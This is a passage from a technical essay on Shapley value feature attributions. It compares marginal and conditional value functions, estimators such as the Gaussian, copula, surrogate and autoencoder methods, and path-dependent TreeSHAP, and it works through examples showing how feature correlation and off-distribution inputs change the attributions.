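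Regression also provides a way to compare estimators on real data, where the true v(S) is unknown. Frye and colleagues average the squared difference between f(x) and the estimated v(S) over test rows and coalitions. This average equals the estimator's mean squared error plus the variation left in the model's output when only x_S is known. That variation is the same for every estimator, so a lower average means a better estimate of the conditional value function. But the average doesn't show how large the remaining error is, and it measures errors in v, which can partly cancel in the attributions.

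On a dataset about drug use with ten yes-or-no features, exact matching was possible and had an error of 0.0436. The error was 0.0441 for the surrogate, 0.0536 for the autoencoder and 0.0634 for marginal replacement. If exact matching is close to the lowest possible error, the autoencoder removed only about half of marginal replacement's excess error, while the surrogate removed nearly all of it. The surrogate also needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision. It had an advantage in this comparison because it is trained to minimize the same error, but an analyst who wants conditional values should minimize that error too.

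For kernel methods such as kernel ridge regression, Chau and colleagues derive a formula for v(S) that requires no sampling. Such a model's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the input and the training rows. If each similarity is a product of one factor per feature, the factors for the kept features are known, and a regression estimates the expected product of the factors for the absent features. Sampling estimators, by contrast, need new draws for each explained input because the kept values change.

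### Testing the estimators on simulated data

Aas and colleagues compared their estimators with KernelSHAP in simulations where they could compute conditional Shapley values almost exactly. They drew 2,000 training rows, fitted a model and explained 100 test predictions, repeating this ten times for each setting. In the simplest setting, the outcome was the sum of three normally distributed features plus a little noise, and the model was linear. The correlation between each pair of features ranged from 0 to 0.98.

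KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but once their correlation exceeded 0.05, every method that accounted for dependence had a smaller average error. The Gaussian estimator was generally the most accurate, as expected with Gaussian data.

These errors measure distance from the conditional Shapley values, which Aas and colleagues define as the true ones. KernelSHAP computes marginal values, so it would have an error by this definition even with unlimited data. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The marginal attribution of x₁ is x₁, while the conditional attribution is x₁ + ρ(x₁ − x₂)/2. For the input (2, 0) and ρ = 0.5, the marginal attribution is 2 and the conditional attribution is 2.5. The simulations measure how well each method estimates the conditional values, but they cannot show that those are the right values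 to estimate.

The best estimator depended on the data. When the features came from two well-separated clusters, weighting similar rows was more accurate than the Gaussian and copula methods. The largest test used ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and a tree-based model from XGBoost:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
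| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Similar rows, σ = 0.1 | 0.307 |
| Similar rows, then copula | 0.236 |
| Similar rows, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

The combined estimators did best, as one would expect given how few close rows there are for large coalitions. The Gaussian method beat the copula, even though the data were far from Gaussian. TreeSHAP was no better than KernelSHAP, although it was supposed to account for some of the dependence.

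Aas and colleagues then explained an XGBoost model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts. KernelSHAP and the combined estimator largely agreed on two features that were almost independent of the rest, but gave very different attributions to two that were strongly related to others. For one customer, the same group of related features raised the predicted risk more than any other group according to the combined estimator, but lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP. Aas and colleagues consider the combined result more trustworthy, but there are no known conditional values to compare it against, so the example mainly shows how much the choice of value function can matter.

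### Choosing an estimator

Olsen and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with eight features, 1,000 training rows and models ranging from linear regression to random forests. The Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate on Gaussian data with dependent features, but this is weak evidence of how they would perform on real data. When the features followed the Burr distribution, which is skewed, an estimator that assumed this distribution did best and a variational autoencoder generally came second.

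The table shows some of their results on real data, using the score from Frye and colleagues, where lower is better. The scales differ, so scores are comparable only within a column. The abalone model predicts the age of shellfish with projection pursuit regression, which sums smooth functions of weighted sums of the features. The diabetes model is linear, and the wine model is a random forest that predicts quality.

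| Estimator | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal replacement | 8.672 | 0.203 | 0.145 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 |
| Similar rows | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 |
| Conditional inference trees | 1.393 | 0.158 | 0.102 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 |
| Linear regression per coalition | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 |
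| Projection pursuit per coalition | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 |
| Random forest per coalition | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 |

In each column, a regression of the same form as the model scores best, sometimes tied with other methods. The abalone features have an average correlation of 0.89, which helps explain why marginal replacement does so badly there. The autoencoder is never best in these columns but is always fairly close, and it doesn't require guessing the right type of regression.

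Olsen and colleagues recommend marginal replacement if the features are nearly independent, since it is simple and accurate in that case. If the analyst knows the approximate distribution of the data, they recommend an estimator that assumes that distribution. Otherwise, they suggest a generative method or a separate regression for each coalition, preferably with regressions of the same form as the model being explained. They found that the regressions did relatively better as dependence increased, and that tuning them usually improved accuracy.

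The methods also differ in speed. In one simulation, the Gaussian method took about 37 minutes of processor time to explain 250 predictions because it ran a slow model almost 16 million times. Projection pursuit, a regression method, took under two minutes to train and then explained all 250 in half a second. Regression therefore suits a system that must explain each prediction immediately. Sampling methods have an advantage when an analyst wants to explain several models fitted to the same data, because the generated values do not depend on the model.

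All these methods require a lot of computation when there are many features. On census data with 14 features and 30,000 training rows, fitting a separate boosted-tree model for each coalition took about 35 days of processor time, and fitting random forests took more than 98 days. The autoencoder took five and a half days and scored almost as well. Several surrogate models ran out of memory because they needed 491 million training rows. For data with many features, Olsen and colleagues suggest using an autoencoder or surrogate model, or grouping the features and explaining the groups.

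Aas and colleagues introduced the shapr package, which implements many of these estimators in R and now also supports Python. The comparison used version 0.2.0, which included marginal replacement, similar rows, the Gaussian and copula methods, and conditional inference trees.

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data because it uses the number of training rows that passed through each branch of a tree. To compute v(S), the algorithm moves down the tree from the top. At a split on a kept feature, it follows the branch that the explained input takes. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training rows that reached the split. The result is a weighted average of the leaf values.

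Take the loan tree from the previous section, which gives low-income applicants a score of 20 and high-income applicants 90 if their debt is low and 60 if it is high. Suppose the tree was trained on these 100 applicants:

| | Low debt | High debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 10 | 40 |
| High income | 40 | 10 |

The applicant whose prediction is being explained has high income and low debt. If only income is known, the algorithm takes the high-income branch and weights the two debt branches by 40/50 and 10/50. This gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84, which is the conditional value. If only debt is known, the algorithm weights each income branch by one half, because 50 applicants followed each branch. This gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 90 = 55, which is the marginal value. The conditional value is 76, because 40 of the 50 low-debt applicants have high incomes.

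A kept feature can affect the weights only at splits below it. Knowing that debt is low should make a high income more likely, but the algorithm has already weighted the income branches by the time it reaches the split on debt. The order of the splits therefore matters. A second tree could split on debt first and then on income, and still give every applicant the same score:

| | Marginal | Conditional | TreeSHAP, income first | TreeSHAP, debt first |
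| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v(∅) | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| v({income}) | 75 | 84 | 84 | 75 |
| v({debt}) | 55 | 76 | 55 | 76 |
| v({income, debt}) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Attribution of income | 29 | 23 | 33.5 | 18.5 |
| Attribution of debt | 9 | 15 | 4.5 | 19.5 |

The two trees make identical predictions from identical data, but income gets most of the credit in one and slightly less than half in the other. Neither pair of attributions lies between the marginal and conditional ones. Each entry for v matches one of the two rules here, but in deeper trees it may match neither.

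Sundararajan and Najmi report Lundberg's explanation that the method assumes the feature distribution generated by the tree. The example also shows a problem with this explanation. For the tree that splits on debt first, that distribution is exactly the table of 100 applicants, so the conditional expectation given high income is 84, but the algorithm returns 75.

### Conditional values and retrained models

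Frye and colleagues tested path-dependent TreeSHAP on the drug-use data. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. They computed the forest's conditional attributions by exact matching and averaged them over people to find how much each feature contributed to its accuracy. They then trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and used the accuracy of these forests as the value function for a second set of Shapley values.

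The original forest's conditional attributions agreed with those from retraining, while TreeSHAP's were roughly similar to the marginal ones. TreeSHAP gave the most predictive feature more credit than the marginal attributions did, and the other features somewhat less. Frye and colleagues attribute this to TreeSHAP favouring early splits, which trees tend to make on the most predictive features. The same happens in the loan tree, where TreeSHAP gives income 33.5 when the tree splits on it first, compared with 29 under the marginal rule.

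The agreement with retraining follows from a limit that Frye and colleagues derive. Let f(x) be the predicted probability of an outcome y, and suppose the model is optimal, so that f(x) = p(y | x). For continuous features, the conditional value function is then

v(S) = ∫ p(x_absent | x_S) p(y | x_S, x_absent) dx_absent

The product inside the integral equals p(y, x_absent | x_S), the joint probability of the outcome and the absent values given the kept ones. Integrating over all possible absent values leaves

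v(S) = p(y | x_S)

This is the best possible prediction of y from the features in S alone, which is also the target when a model is retrained on those features. The same reasoning applies to a model that predicts a number. If f(x) = E[Y | x], then v(S) = E[Y | x_S].

For a very good model, a conditional attribution thus shows how much each feature helps to predict the outcome, which can include features the model doesn't use (see the next section). For a poor model, v(S) is still the best guess of the model's output given x_S, but it may be far from the best prediction of the outcome. The forest in the test was not optimal, with an accuracy of 82%, so the close agreement was not guaranteed. But the test used one dataset and compared averages over many people, whose individual attributions could differ more.

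### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

Drawing more values reduces the random error in a conditional attribution, but it cannot correct a wrong assumption about the distribution. Whitehouse and colleagues' intervals for average marginal importance cannot be applied directly to conditional importance, because it also depends on an estimated distribution of the absent features for every coalition.

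Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, proposes intervals for a measure of a feature's importance across the population. The measure starts with the squared error of v(S) as a guess of the model's prediction:

V(S) = −E[(f(X) − v(S))²]

A feature's importance is its Shapley value under V, which is how much knowing the feature reduces this error, averaged over all orders in which the features can be added. Gnasso knows of no earlier method that gives valid large-sample intervals for conditional importance, and notes that shapr does not provide intervals with established coverage.

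The method divides the data into three parts. For each part, it fits a copula to the other two and uses it to draw absent values. Gnasso then divides the B draws into two halves, averages each half and multiplies the two averages' differences from f(x). The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so it does not inflate the product on average. Squaring the difference between f(x) and a single average of all B draws would overstate the error, because that average is noisy. The importance estimate is the mean over all rows, and the interval uses the ordinary standard error of that mean.

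In simulations with 500 rows and five independent Gaussian features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of cases, depending on the feature. Each figure comes from 100 simulated datasets, so it could easily be off by about four percentage points. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other. Gnasso reports that more data does not fix this, because the standard error understates how much the estimate varies when features are nearly collinear.

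The copula also has to match how the features depend on each other. When two features tended to take very low values together, intervals based on a Gaussian copula had coverage of 80% and 88% for them. Gnasso's two real applications also use a Gaussian copula, to rank the ingredients of concrete and the predictors of California house prices. All eight features were statistically significant in each case, but if the copula is wrong, the intervals are centred on the wrong importance values. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting the importance of the correlated features as a group, or using the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate the standard error.

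## How correlation moves credit between features

A linear model with two inputs can show how marginal and conditional attributions differ. Let f(x₁, x₂) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ.

Under both rules, v(∅) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. The rules disagree only when one feature is known and the other is absent. The marginal rule leaves the absent feature at its overall mean of 0. The conditional rule uses its mean given the known value, which is ρ times that value:

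| | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v({1}) | b₁x₁ | b₁x₁ + ρb₂x₁ |
| v({2}) | b₂x₂ | b₂x₂ + ρb₁x₂ |

Feature 1 adds v({1}) − v(∅) when it joins first and v({1, 2}) − v({2}) when it joins second. Under the marginal rule, both differences equal b₁x₁, so the attributions are simply b₁x₁ and b₂x₂. Under the conditional rule, the differences are b₁x₁ + ρb₂x₁ and b₁x₁ − ρb₁x₂. Averaging them, and doing the same for feature 2, gives

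φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

φ₂ = b₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(b₁x₂ − b₂x₁)

The last terms are equal and opposite, so correlation moves credit from one feature to the other without changing the total. Feature 1 gains half of ρb₂x₁, the part of feature 2's contribution that x₁ predicts, and loses half of ρb₁x₂, the part of its own contribution that x₂ predicts.

Some examples show how much can move:

| Weights | ρ | Input | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
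| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | (2, 2) | 2 and 0 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | (2, −1) | 2 and 0 | 2.45 and −0.45 |
| (1, −3) | 0.8 | (1, 1) | 1 and −3 | −0.6 and −1.4 |
| (2, −3) | 0.8 | (1, 1) | 2 and −3 | 0 and −1 |

In the first two rows, the model never uses feature 2, but the conditional rule gives it positive or negative credit. For the input (2, −1), if x₂ is learned first, the expected prediction falls from 0 to −0.9, and learning x₁ then raises it by 2.9 to 2. Feature 1 therefore gets more credit than the whole prediction. This input would be extremely rare, since x₂ = −1 is more than six standard deviations below its expected value given x₁ = 2.

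The input in the last two rows is ordinary. Suppose the first feature is income and the second is debt, and the model's score rises with income and falls with debt. In the third row, learning that the applicant has a high income lowers the expected score to −1.4, because high earners in these data tend to have more debt. If debt is already known, learning the income raises the score by 0.2. The two effects average −0.6, so income gets a negative attribution even though higher income raises the model's score. If the weight on income is 2, the two effects cancel and income gets zero attribution, even though the model uses it.

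*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives the same formulas from the means, variances and correlation alone. The formulas also require each feature's conditional mean to be linear in the other feature, which holds for jointly normal data but can fail elsewhere. Suppose x₁ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and x₂ = x₁². Their correlation is zero, but x₁ determines x₂. For the model f = x₂ and the input (1, 1), the conditional rule gives each feature 1/6, while the marginal rule gives 0 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. A low correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the two rules agree.

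When two features are almost perfectly correlated, realistic inputs have x₁ ≈ x₂, and the conditional rule splits their combined attribution about equally, whatever the weights. Chen and colleagues found this in their simulation with weights 1, 2 and 3, after correlating only the second and third features. For the input (1, 1, 1), the formulas give these two features attributions of 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1. The first feature keeps its attribution of 1. Higher correlations also made the conditional attributions slower to estimate by sampling coalitions.

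For linear models with more features, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that the conditional attribution of a feature with a weight of zero is guaranteed to be zero only if the feature is independent of all the others.

### Credit for features the model never uses

Sundararajan and Najmi construct a case in which an unused feature gets half the credit. The model is f = x₂², and the data contain three kinds of rows:

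| Share of rows | x₁ | x₂ | x₂² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| almost none | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| just under half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| just under half | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The model predicts 25 for the explained input, (5, 5), and its average prediction is about 2.5. Either value alone identifies the row, so whichever feature joins first adds 22.5 and the other adds nothing. Each feature gets 11.25 of the credit, although x₁ has no effect on the model's output.

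The amount of credit depends on the input. For (1, 2), x₁ gets almost none, because knowing that x₁ = 1 rules out only the rare first row. An unused feature can look important for one person and irrelevant for another, even though the model doesn't use it for either.

Conditional attributions can also move in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, the model is f = 100x₁ + x₂, and the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 always adds one point to the output. But when x₁ = 1, the same change lowers the conditional attribution of x₂ from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because x₂ = 0 occurs only alongside x₁ = 1, which adds 100 points, so observing x₂ = 0 sharply raises the expected output. The marginal attribution of x₂ rises from −2/3 to 1/3, matching the one-point increase in the output.

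Features that a model doesn't use can get credit in real datasets as well as artificial ones. In Sundararajan and Najmi's linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features have a weight of zero, but the conditional rule gave them nonzero attributions.

Chen and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). They computed conditional attributions twice, once for the model's four features and once with BMI added as a fifth. BMI received substantial credit because it is correlated with features the model uses, and the other features received relatively less. BMI received no credit under the marginal rule.

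### Why the list of features matters

The mortality example shows that a conditional explanation depends on which unused features are included, even though this choice doesn't affect the model. Adding an unused feature can change every other attribution under the conditional rule, but it changes none of them under the marginal rule.

This also explains a result that Sundararajan and Najmi present as a failure of linearity. Using the three kinds of rows in the table above, they add a second model, f = x₁, to the first, which gives x₂² + x₁. They treat each original model as having only the feature it uses. For the input (5, 5), x₂ gets 22.5 from the first model and nothing from the second. The sum predicts 30, against an average of about 3.5. Its two features share the difference equally, so x₂ gets 13.25 instead of 22.5.

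But the comparison changes the list of features. If both features are always on the list, x₂ gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. Linearity holds as long as the list stays the same. Sundararajan and Najmi also report large failures for an ensemble of two small trees fitted to the diabetes data. Each tree could split on at most three features, so the lists may well have differed there too.

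For a practitioner, the dependence on the list of features is arguably more troubling than a broken axiom would be. Suppose a model uses only income. If an analyst adds nine exact copies of income to the explanation, any one of the ten features is enough to determine the prediction, so each gets a tenth of the credit. Income then looks like a minor factor, even though the model uses nothing else. Near-copies are common in real data, such as several measures of the same person's wealth, and including or dropping one would change how important the others appear.

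### Keeping a feature as an intervention

Janzing and colleagues argue that the conditional rule measures the wrong thing. They treat the model as a causal system in which the inputs cause the output, and they distinguish an applicant's true features from the numbers someone enters into the program. The two are normally the same, but the program would accept other numbers, so one can ask how the output would change if someone entered a high income, whatever the applicant really earns.

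In Judea Pearl's notation for causal analysis, do(X₁ = x₁) means setting X₁ to x₁ instead of observing it. With two inputs, the expected outputs are

observing: E[f(X) | X₁ = x₁] = Σ f(x₁, x₂) p(x₂ | x₁)

setting: E[f(X) | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ f(x₁, x₂) p(x₂)

with both sums over the possible values of x₂. A high observed income changes what one should expect about debt, perhaps because both depend on the applicant's profession. Entering a high income into the program does not change the debt figure entered beside it, so debt keeps its ordinary distribution. The same reasoning applies to any coalition:

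E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_absent)]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. If keeping a feature means setting an input, the marginal rule is exact and the conditional rule is wrong. Setting an input also leaves the relationships among the absent inputs intact, which supports drawing their values together from whole rows rather than from each column separately.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the argument with the model f = x₁ and two binary features that are always equal and take each value with probability 1/2. Observing that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because x₁ must then also be 1. The conditional rule therefore gives x₂ a credit of 1/4 for the input (1, 1). Setting x₂ to 1 leaves the expected output at 1/2, and the marginal rule gives x₂ zero credit.

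The marginal rule intervenes on the program's inputs, so the analyst does not need to know whether income affects debt or debt affects income. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) also describes the rule as an intervention on values in the computer.

The equation is correct, so a critic of the causal argument has to reject the premise that keeping a feature means setting an input. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP instead treats v(S) as the expected output when someone knows only the features in S. Knowing a person's income is more like observing it than setting it. The causal argument is convincing if the question is how the program turns inputs into an output, but it doesn't show that this is the only question an attribution could answer.

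Rozenfeld tries to close this gap by arguing that the conditional rule itself implies false causal claims. In a model with two features where x₁ causes x₂, one way of assigning causal credit gives x₁ v({1}) − v(∅) and x₂ the remaining v({1, 2}) − v({1}). If x₂ causes x₁ instead, x₂ gets v({2}) − v(∅) and x₁ gets the remaining v({1, 2}) − v({2}). Rozenfeld points out that the conditional Shapley value is the average of these two assignments. On this reading, using the conditional rule amounts to assuming that correlated features cause each other, which confuses correlation with causation.

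The algebra is right, but it only restates the definition of a Shapley value for two features, which averages over the two orders in which they can be added. These orders don't have to be causal. They could be the orders in which someone learns an applicant's income and debt, and learning about debt from income requires only a correlation. Rozenfeld's result is a good reason not to interpret conditional attributions causally, but it doesn't show that the conditional rule is "fundamentally flawed", as he concludes, because a defender of the rule can interpret the attributions another way.

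### Credit as information

Defenders of the conditional rule say that an unused feature deserves credit for the information it carries. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) quotes Jethani and colleagues, who distinguish a model's dependence on "the information communicated by each feature" from its algebraic dependence. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a model that uses BMI but not weight. Someone who learns a person's weight can better guess their BMI, and hence the model's prediction. On this view, the conditional rule correctly credits weight for that information.

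*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) presents a pair of models that I think are a harder case for the marginal rule.

 Suppose two features always have the same value, with an average of 0. The models f = x₂ and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 then make identical predictions for every real input. For the input (2, 2), they have these attributions:

| | f = x₂ | g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
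| Marginal | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Conditional | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The marginal rule distinguishes the models, but only by running them on inputs such as (2, 0), which never occur. It may be close to arbitrary which of the two models a training procedure produces. Chen, Covert and colleagues compare this with ordinary linear regression, where correlated features can have very different coefficients in equally accurate models. The difference between f and g is a distraction for someone who wants to learn about the people in the data, but it matters a great deal to an engineer if the two features are readings from separate sensors and one sensor might break.

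The information argument also has weaknesses. If attributions measured how much each feature reveals, they would not depend on how many copies of it the analyst lists. An informative feature would also not get zero, but income gets exactly zero in the fourth row of the earlier table of examples, even though learning it changes the expected score whether or not debt is known. A Shapley value averages changes that can have opposite signs, so it measures how far a feature moves the expected prediction on average rather than how much the feature reveals.

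A feature can also receive credit without adding anything to the others. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ directly influences the outcome. Once X₃ is known, X₁ does not help to predict the outcome. A Shapley value based on predictive accuracy still gives X₁ credit, because it also includes coalitions that lack X₃. Conditional attributions of a prediction average over the same coalitions, so a large value for BMI doesn't mean that adding BMI would improve the mortality model.

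Readers can also easily mistake information about the prediction for information about the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) discusses suppressor variables, which a model uses even though they have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone, where signal and noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The model f = x₁ − x₂ predicts the signal perfectly. The noise alone gives no information about the signal, but the model uses it to correct x₁.

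For the input (2, 0), the prediction is 2. The marginal attributions are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because the noise is at its average. The conditional attributions are 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Someone who knows only that x₁ = 2 should expect a signal of 1, since half of the reading is probably noise. Learning from x₂ that there was no noise raises this to 2. The credit for x₂ reflects information it provides only in combination with x₁, so it is not evidence that x₂ is associated with the outcome.

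Both sides appeal to fairness. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional attributions can help detect bias, because a model may rely on a sensitive feature indirectly, through correlated features, even after its developers have removed that feature. Sundararajan and Najmi worry instead that an auditor who sees credit for a feature the model correctly ignores may wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it.

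The moving company example shows why both concerns are reasonable. If the company's model uses only lifting ability, the conditional rule can still give credit to gender, because the two are correlated. This correctly indicates that recommendations differ between men and women. But the credit would be the same whether the company chose lifting ability because the job requires it or as a way to exclude women, so an auditor needs other evidence to determine the reason. If the aim is only to find out whether predictions are associated with a sensitive feature, comparing predictions across groups is simpler. Chen and colleagues note that correlation analysis can also identify features that stand in for a sensitive one.

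### Accuracy tests that assume the answer

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments to show that the marginal rule is the better choice. They used linear models, for which the difference between a prediction and the average prediction is a sum with one term per feature:

f(x) − E[f(X)] = Σ b_j(x_j − E[X_j])

They took each term, b_j(x_j − E[X_j]), as the true attribution of feature j and measured how far the marginal and conditional attributions were from it.

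The first experiment used three normally distributed features with random covariances. One feature had a weight of zero and the others had random weights, and the experiment was repeated 1,000 times. The second used ten features, three of them with a weight of zero. The third used real smartphone measurements recorded to recognize what a person was doing. Each of its 1,000 runs picked four of the 561 features at random, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained a random row. Marginal attributions were computed with the shap package and conditional ones with shapr, which weighted rows by similarity in the smartphone experiment. In histograms of the errors, the marginal attributions were closer to the assumed truth.

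For a linear model, the marginal rule computes exactly b_j(x_j − E[X_j]), however strongly the features are correlated. Its only possible source of error here was estimation, such as using a sample of rows to estimate the mean. That error disappears for features with a weight of zero, and Janzing and colleagues report that the most precise marginal results came mainly from those features.

The conditional rule, by contrast, has an "error" even when the conditional distributions are estimated perfectly. With two standardized features, that error is (ρ/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂), the amount of credit that correlation moves. The smartphone experiment adds the error from estimating those distributions, so readers can't tell from its histogram how much of the total comes from poor estimates and how much from the different definition.

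The conditional attributions add up to the same total as the terms in the prediction formula, so the formula's terms are not the only candidate for the true attribution, even though there is one per feature. Taking them as the truth assumes that an attribution should describe exactly how the model combines its inputs.

The simulations by Aas and colleagues have the same problem in reverse, because they count the conditional attributions as the true ones. For f = x₁ with ρ = 0.9 and the input (2, 2), the conditional attributions are 1.1 and 0.9, and the marginal attributions are 2 and 0. The two methods differ by 0.9 on each feature, which is the conditional method's error by the standard of Janzing and colleagues and the marginal method's error by the standard of Aas and colleagues. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of predictions generally have no ground truth, which is why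 they used simulated data.

These experiments are useful for comparing estimators that share a target, such as two ways of approximating the conditional distribution. Raskutti and colleagues argue more generally that researchers should benchmark methods against one another only if the methods are known to target the same notion of an irrelevant feature. The marginal and conditional rules target different notions, so a test between them has to judge them by the purpose of the explanation, as Chen and colleagues tried to do with loan applicants and with genes linked to drug response.

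## What goes wrong when the model is given combinations that never occur

If features are dependent, the marginal rule creates some spliced rows whose values never occur together, and the attributions depend on whatever the model returns for those rows.

Suppose a model f has two binary features that are always equal: both are 0 with probability 1/2, and both are 1 with probability 1/2. The model returns 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). It also returns values for the two inputs that never occur, a = f(0, 1) and b = f(1, 0).

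We explain the prediction for (1, 1) using (0, 0) and (1, 1) as the background rows. Keeping only feature 1 means setting it to 1, its value in the explained input, in both rows. This gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), where the model returns b and 1. Keeping only feature 2 gives (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the model returns a and 1.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v(∅) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v({1}) | (1 + b)/2 | 1 |
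| v({2}) | (1 + a)/2 | 1 |
| v({1, 2}) | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal rule, feature 1 adds b/2 when it joins first and (1 − a)/2 when it joins second. Averaging these, and doing the same for feature 2, gives

φ₁ = (1 + b − a)/4

φ₂ = (1 + a − b)/4

Under the conditional rule, either feature alone determines the prediction, so each gets 0.25 whatever a and b are. Here are three models that fit the description:

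| Model | a = f(0, 1) | b = f(1, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₁ + 9x₁(1 − x₂) | 0 | 10 | 2.75 and −2.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

All three models make the same predictions for the inputs that occur. For the first two, the marginal rule gives all the credit to the feature that appears in the formula. For the third, it gives feature 1 more than five times the total credit of 0.5 and feature 2 a large negative share, because of the model's output for one input that never occurs.

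The attributions add up to 0.5 for every model, so checking the total would not reveal the problem. Averaging over many inputs doesn't remove it either. For (0, 0), the third model's marginal attributions are −2.75 and 2.25, so a ranking by average absolute attribution would make both features look roughly ten times as important as under the conditional rule.

The marginal attributions depend only on the difference between a and b. If a model returned 1,000 for both impossible inputs, each feature would get 0.25, the same as under the conditional rule. The two rules can therefore agree even when a model's outputs on spliced rows are unreasonable.

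### Models that agree on all real data

More models like these are easy to construct. Frye and colleagues note that when features depend on one another, the data satisfy one or more equations, such as x₁ − x₂ = 0 in the example. Adding a multiple of x₁ − x₂ to a model's formula leaves its predictions for real inputs unchanged, because the added term is zero for all of them, but the term isn't zero on spliced rows. Adding c(x₁ − x₂) to the first model in the table changes its marginal attributions to 0.5 + c/2 and −c/2, so some choice of c will produce any given pair of attributions that adds up to 0.5.

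Testing a model's accuracy cannot detect this. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) point out in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that a model can match the true function on all the data, and so have no training or test error, while its marginal attributions differ drastically from those of the true function.

The features do not have to be exactly equal for this to happen. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that two models' conditional attributions differ by no more than their predictions on real data do, measured by root mean square. Marginal attributions are guaranteed to be similar only if the models also make similar predictions for spliced rows.

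In one of their examples, two features measure the same quantity, which has a variance of 1, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.01. The model f = 10(x₁ − x₂) therefore usually predicts values between −0.3 and 0.3. For the input (1, 0.99), it predicts 0.1. The conditional attributions are about 0.05 each, while the marginal ones are 10 and −9.9. If the multiplier grows but the errors shrink faster, the predictions approach zero while the marginal attributions grow without limit.

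Marginal replacement can give features nonzero attributions even when a model returns zero everywhere except in a region with no data. For example, suppose 20% of people are under 16, 20% are retired, and nobody is both. A model returns 100 for a retired child and 0 for anyone else. To explain its prediction for a ten-year-old, the marginal rule fixes the child's age and takes retirement status from the background rows. Since 20% of those rows are retired, the average prediction rises from 0 to 20. The child's age gets an attribution of 10 and not being retired gets −10, although the model predicts 0 for every real person.

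Miroshnikov and colleagues worked at Discover Financial Services, a US lender. US lenders must tell rejected applicants which attributes contributed to the decision. Lenders also retrain their models periodically. If the old and new models agree on real applicants but differ on spliced rows, the lender could make the same decisions but give different reasons for them.

Frye and colleagues found a similar disagreement between two neural networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of rows, but the average marginal credit for sex vanished in one of them. The conditional attributions were similar for both. A developer can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from marginal explanations. An auditor could not determine from conditional attributions whether the model relies on the feature either,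 as the moving company example showed.

### How trees and neural networks fill the gaps

A learning algorithm chooses a model based on the model's errors on the training rows. In the example with two equal features, no training row is (0, 1) or (1, 0), so a and b have no effect on those errors. The values of a and b depend on the type of model and sometimes on chance.

When two features always equal the target, a linear regression without an intercept fits perfectly if its two weights add up to 1. Weights of 10 and −9 satisfy this, but they give marginal attributions of 5 and −4.5 when both features are 0.5 above their means. Ridge regression avoids this because it penalizes large weights and so chooses equal ones.

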